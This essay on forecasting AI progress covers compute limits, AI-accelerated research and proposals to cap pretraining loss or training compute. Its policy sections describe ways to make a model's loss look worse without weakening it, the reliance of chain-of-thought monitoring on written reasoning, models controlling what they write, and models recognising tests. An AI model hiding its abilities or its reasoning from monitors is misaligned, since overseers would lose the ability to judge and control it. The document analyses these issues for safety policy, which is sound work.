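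The range must also allow for channels that nobody has developed yet. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes several candidates, including world models, which learn from sights and sounds how actions change their surroundings. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has founded AMI Labs to build them. A robot running an early world model, Meta's V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had not seen before. A good world model could let an AI system try out actions in simulation so that it needs far less real experience, but so far this works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

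Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a new channel will add 15 points next year, about as much as o1 gained over GPT-4o. The average forecast rises by 3 points, but the most likely contribution is still zero. The forecaster should therefore raise the upper end of the range and leave the central forecast almost unchanged. A central forecast of 19 would be too high if the channel adds nothing and too low if it adds 15 points.

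### What could slow everything at once?

The most obvious common cause is a shortage of compute, since every channel competes for the same chips.

Losing chips once does much less damage to a company than a lasting slowdown in the growth of its compute. ChinaTalk notes that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind relatively little. If compute normally quadruples every year, losing half of it sets the company back six months. If compute only doubles each year, the delay keeps growing, because the company needs four years for the growth it used to get in two.

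Epoch AI argued in 2025 that construction times will slow growth in this way. It estimated that every tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the time between deciding on a project and using it, because larger sites need more power, equipment and building work. Suppose investors pay for the next tenfold increase only after they have seen the previous one working. Compute then grows 3.2-fold a year if each round takes two years, 2.2-fold if it takes three, and 1.8-fold if it takes four. Confident investors can avoid some of this slowdown by ordering the next site early, but they then risk far more money if demand disappoints.

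Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated the effect on ability in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). In their model, time horizons depend on training compute and on the efficiency of methods, and efficiency in turn depends on how much compute a company invests in research. A simplified version is

$$g_H = a\,(g_C + g_A), \qquad g_A = b\,g_C \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_H = a\,(1+b)\,g_C$$

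where *g_H*, *g_C* and *g_A* are the exponential growth rates of the horizon, compute and efficiency, and *a* and *b* are constants. If growth in compute slows from fourfold to twofold a year, its exponential rate halves. The doubling time of the horizon then goes from 131 to 262 days.

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projections of its compute and found that AI models would reach an 80 percent time horizon of one month seven years later than they would if the past trend simply continued. The result depends on the assumption that better methods can't keep coming faster without more compute. The evidence for that assumption is thin, because compute and time horizons grew steadily together from 2019 to 2025, and there has been no long period in which compute growth slowed and nothing else changed.

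Research could also get harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, as economists have found in other industries. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady pace because the industry kept hiring. AI companies have also expanded quickly, so new ideas could already be much harder to find even though progress has been steady.

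### Feedback from AI research

AI systems that do research could supply the extra effort. Economists often describe research with an equation like

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI methods, *R* is the research effort, *λ* is how much extra effort helps, and *β* is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *R* stays constant, the growth rate of *A* falls as *A* rises. But if AI does the research and the amount of work it can do rises in proportion to *A*, so does *R*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A* raised to the power *λ* − *β*.

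With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4, every doubling of efficiency makes growth 15 percent faster. If we swap the two numbers, every doubling makes it 13 percent slower. Modest changes in two quantities that nobody has measured well are therefore enough to turn an acceleration into a gradual slowdown. The equation also assumes that research effort can grow without more chips. If AI researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments, *R* can't grow as fast as *A*.

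METR's *expenditure horizon*, introduced in July 2026, bears on part of this question. It is the budget at which spending on an AI agent and spending on a person yield the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, which used a public contest in which people try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR concluded from interviews and an AI model's estimates that people spend about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, on each one-percent speed-up. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already heavily optimized.

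GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, while $10,000 spent on people would have bought an estimated 4 percent. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The agents could be good value for small improvements, but each additional dollar spent on them brought a smaller gain. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 percent of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original.

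This is a reason to doubt that companies can replace researchers simply by buying more AI labour, at least with models from the first half of 2026. It doesn't conflict with METR's later finding that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the old rate, because people there still direct the work and agents can save them time on small tasks. How much time agents save is also uncertain. METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of about fourfold for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and twofold in one of METR's own surveys, but notes that both reports include strong warnings about interpreting such figures.

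METR investigated Anthropic and observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He adds that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so readers can't judge how hard METR looked or what it would have counted as a bottleneck. The result surprised experts, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Forecasters should take the feedback seriously, but METR's finding covers one company over about a year, and a chip shortage could start to limit research long after the first speed-up.

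### Forecasts that remain open

Forecasters currently disagree mainly about which of these forces will be stronger. Toby Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027, which fits his arguments about the one-time gain from RL and the running cost of longer reasoning.

The AI Futures Project puts more weight on feedback. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* that Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline is now an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability) in 2027. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even if no one tried to slow AI development.

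Naam objects that influential forecasts predict that in 2027 AI will do tasks that take people years. OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks imply a 50 percent horizon of about 2.2 hours in October 2026, doubling about every five months. Reaching one working year, or 2,000 hours, by the end of 2027 would take nearly ten doublings, or one every six weeks. So anyone who expects AI to do a year's work alone by then must also expect a large acceleration on messy work. But an intelligence explosion might not require AI to do such long tasks if people can divide the research into short ones.

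The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is at the slow end of the range of forecasts. In a survey in April and May 2026, its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey's definition is demanding because it requires the AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could automate AI research years before it met that standard, so the panel's dates conflict less with AI Futures Project's than they seem to.

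The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts for governments, describes three plausible paths for AI progress through 2030. Progress could plateau, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. Shortages of data or energy could cause a plateau, and AI that speeds up AI research could cause an acceleration. This range is wide, but it seems right for a reader with no strong view about bottlenecks.

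Results from 2027 should help narrow the disagreement. If the best ECI score rises from Fable 5.2's 174 at 15 points a year, it will be about 190 at the end of 2027. At twice that pace it will be about 206, and at half, about 182. OpenAI's loss was 0.76 in November 2026. A year later it would be 0.72 at the average rate since GPT-4, or 0.60 at the faster rate of 2026, unless the irreducible loss slows the decline first. A score near 182 would support Ord, and one near 206 together with a steep fall in loss would support AI Futures Project. A score around 190 would leave the disagreement roughly unchanged.

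Mowshowitz warns against treating every missed date as a refutation, because half of the events a well-calibrated forecaster predicts will happen after the predicted median. Suppose one person gives an event in 2027 a probability of 50 percent and another gives it 5 percent. If it doesn't happen, the evidence favours the second person by 0.95 to 0.5, or about two to one, but if it does, the evidence favours the first by ten to one. So if 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, people with short timelines should lose some credibility, but much less than their critics should lose if one occurs.

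### Should developers limit loss?

A limit on loss may be a poor way to control overall AI progress if the loss curve is a poor guide to it. OpenAI's Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not go past a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He also wants shared testing rules in place before anyone uses a model in the range of 0.68 to 0.70, where he expects new transformative abilities.

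Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't reflect progress from RL. Suppose developers had agreed on a minimum loss of 0.89. GPT-4.5, with a loss of 0.876, would have been forbidden, but o3, at 0.902, would have been allowed even though it scored 12 points higher on AECI. Kaplan also warns that companies could easily make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his essay.

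*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of such a trick. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that at once. A subtler version might give one token in twenty a tenth of the probability it should have. This adds ln(10)/20, or about 0.115, to the loss, enough to make a model with a loss of 0.76 look about as weak as GPT-4.5. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could inspect the training data and methods, and briefly train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

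The third objection concerns safety. If developers can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into RL, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. IT之家 reports that scores on automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as the pretrained models get larger. This is weak evidence that larger pretrained models are safer, since it comes from four models that probably differ in more than size. Kaplan also notes that newer models are better at recognising when someone is testing them.

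His example of GPT-4.5 and o3 shows that a limit on loss alone wouldn't limit overall ability. But Pachocki wanted other measurements too, and listed progress outside pretraining among the metric's weaknesses. The example is also a weaker objection if the purpose is to keep models from becoming too capable for the available monitoring. Much of o3's extra ability depends on reasoning that it writes down, where people can check it. A base model with a lower loss can do more without writing anything, and Kaplan concedes that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning internally. For that purpose, it might make sense to stop GPT-4.5 before o3. This argument gets weaker if models learn to control what they write, and IT之家 reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 can already do this on request better than earlier models.

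Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss even though they share many of the doubts. They think it plausible that current base models are already good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems under the same limit. They also worry about an overhang, a stock of better methods that companies discover but can't yet use. After a one-year halt, a company could make a year's progress in a single run by applying a year's growth in compute and efficiency. Rivals could also steal the unused methods.

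Still, a delay gives people more time to prepare, and Larsen and colleagues think it is worthwhile unless the later catch-up does more harm. They would prefer to restrict research into better pretraining methods as well, so that fewer new methods would be available for the catch-up. That seems much harder to enforce, because an auditor can measure a finished model but has to watch a whole company to know which ideas it is pursuing.

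Kaplan would combine several measures, including ability scores for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research. According to IT之家, he also wants outside auditors working inside the companies, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop its successor. These measures fit his aim of preventing AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. But developers can apply most of them only after training a model. They can predict loss from small runs before starting a large one, so a limit on loss could stop a dangerous model from being trained. I would use that limit as an early warning alongside Kaplan's tests, with independent auditors checking both.

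### Thresholds for training compute

Limits on training compute are an even weaker guide to progress than loss, because loss at least reflects better methods and data. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, who prefers loss to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

If efficiency triples every year, a developer can match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP in just over two years. If it grows sixfold a year, this takes about 15 months. A fixed threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models. This seems to have happened already, since some Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, as Anthropic proposes for large developers, would offset just over two years of efficiency gains at the slower rate, or about 15 months at the faster one. Lawmakers would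 then have to lower it again.

California's SB 53 avoids one weakness of a loss limit. Developers must count compute from RL and other later training as well as pretraining, so they can't stay below the threshold by moving work between stages. They don't have to count the compute customers use when a model reasons for longer, and a distilled model can also stay below the threshold.

These errors matter less for a rule that only requires paperwork than for one that forbids training. If a harmless model crosses a reporting threshold, its developer has to publish some documents, while a ban on the same model could waste a year of the company's work. Regulators can therefore set a reporting threshold low enough to catch most capable models. To decide whether a developer may continue, they would need to test the finished model with the reasoning time and tools that customers will give it.
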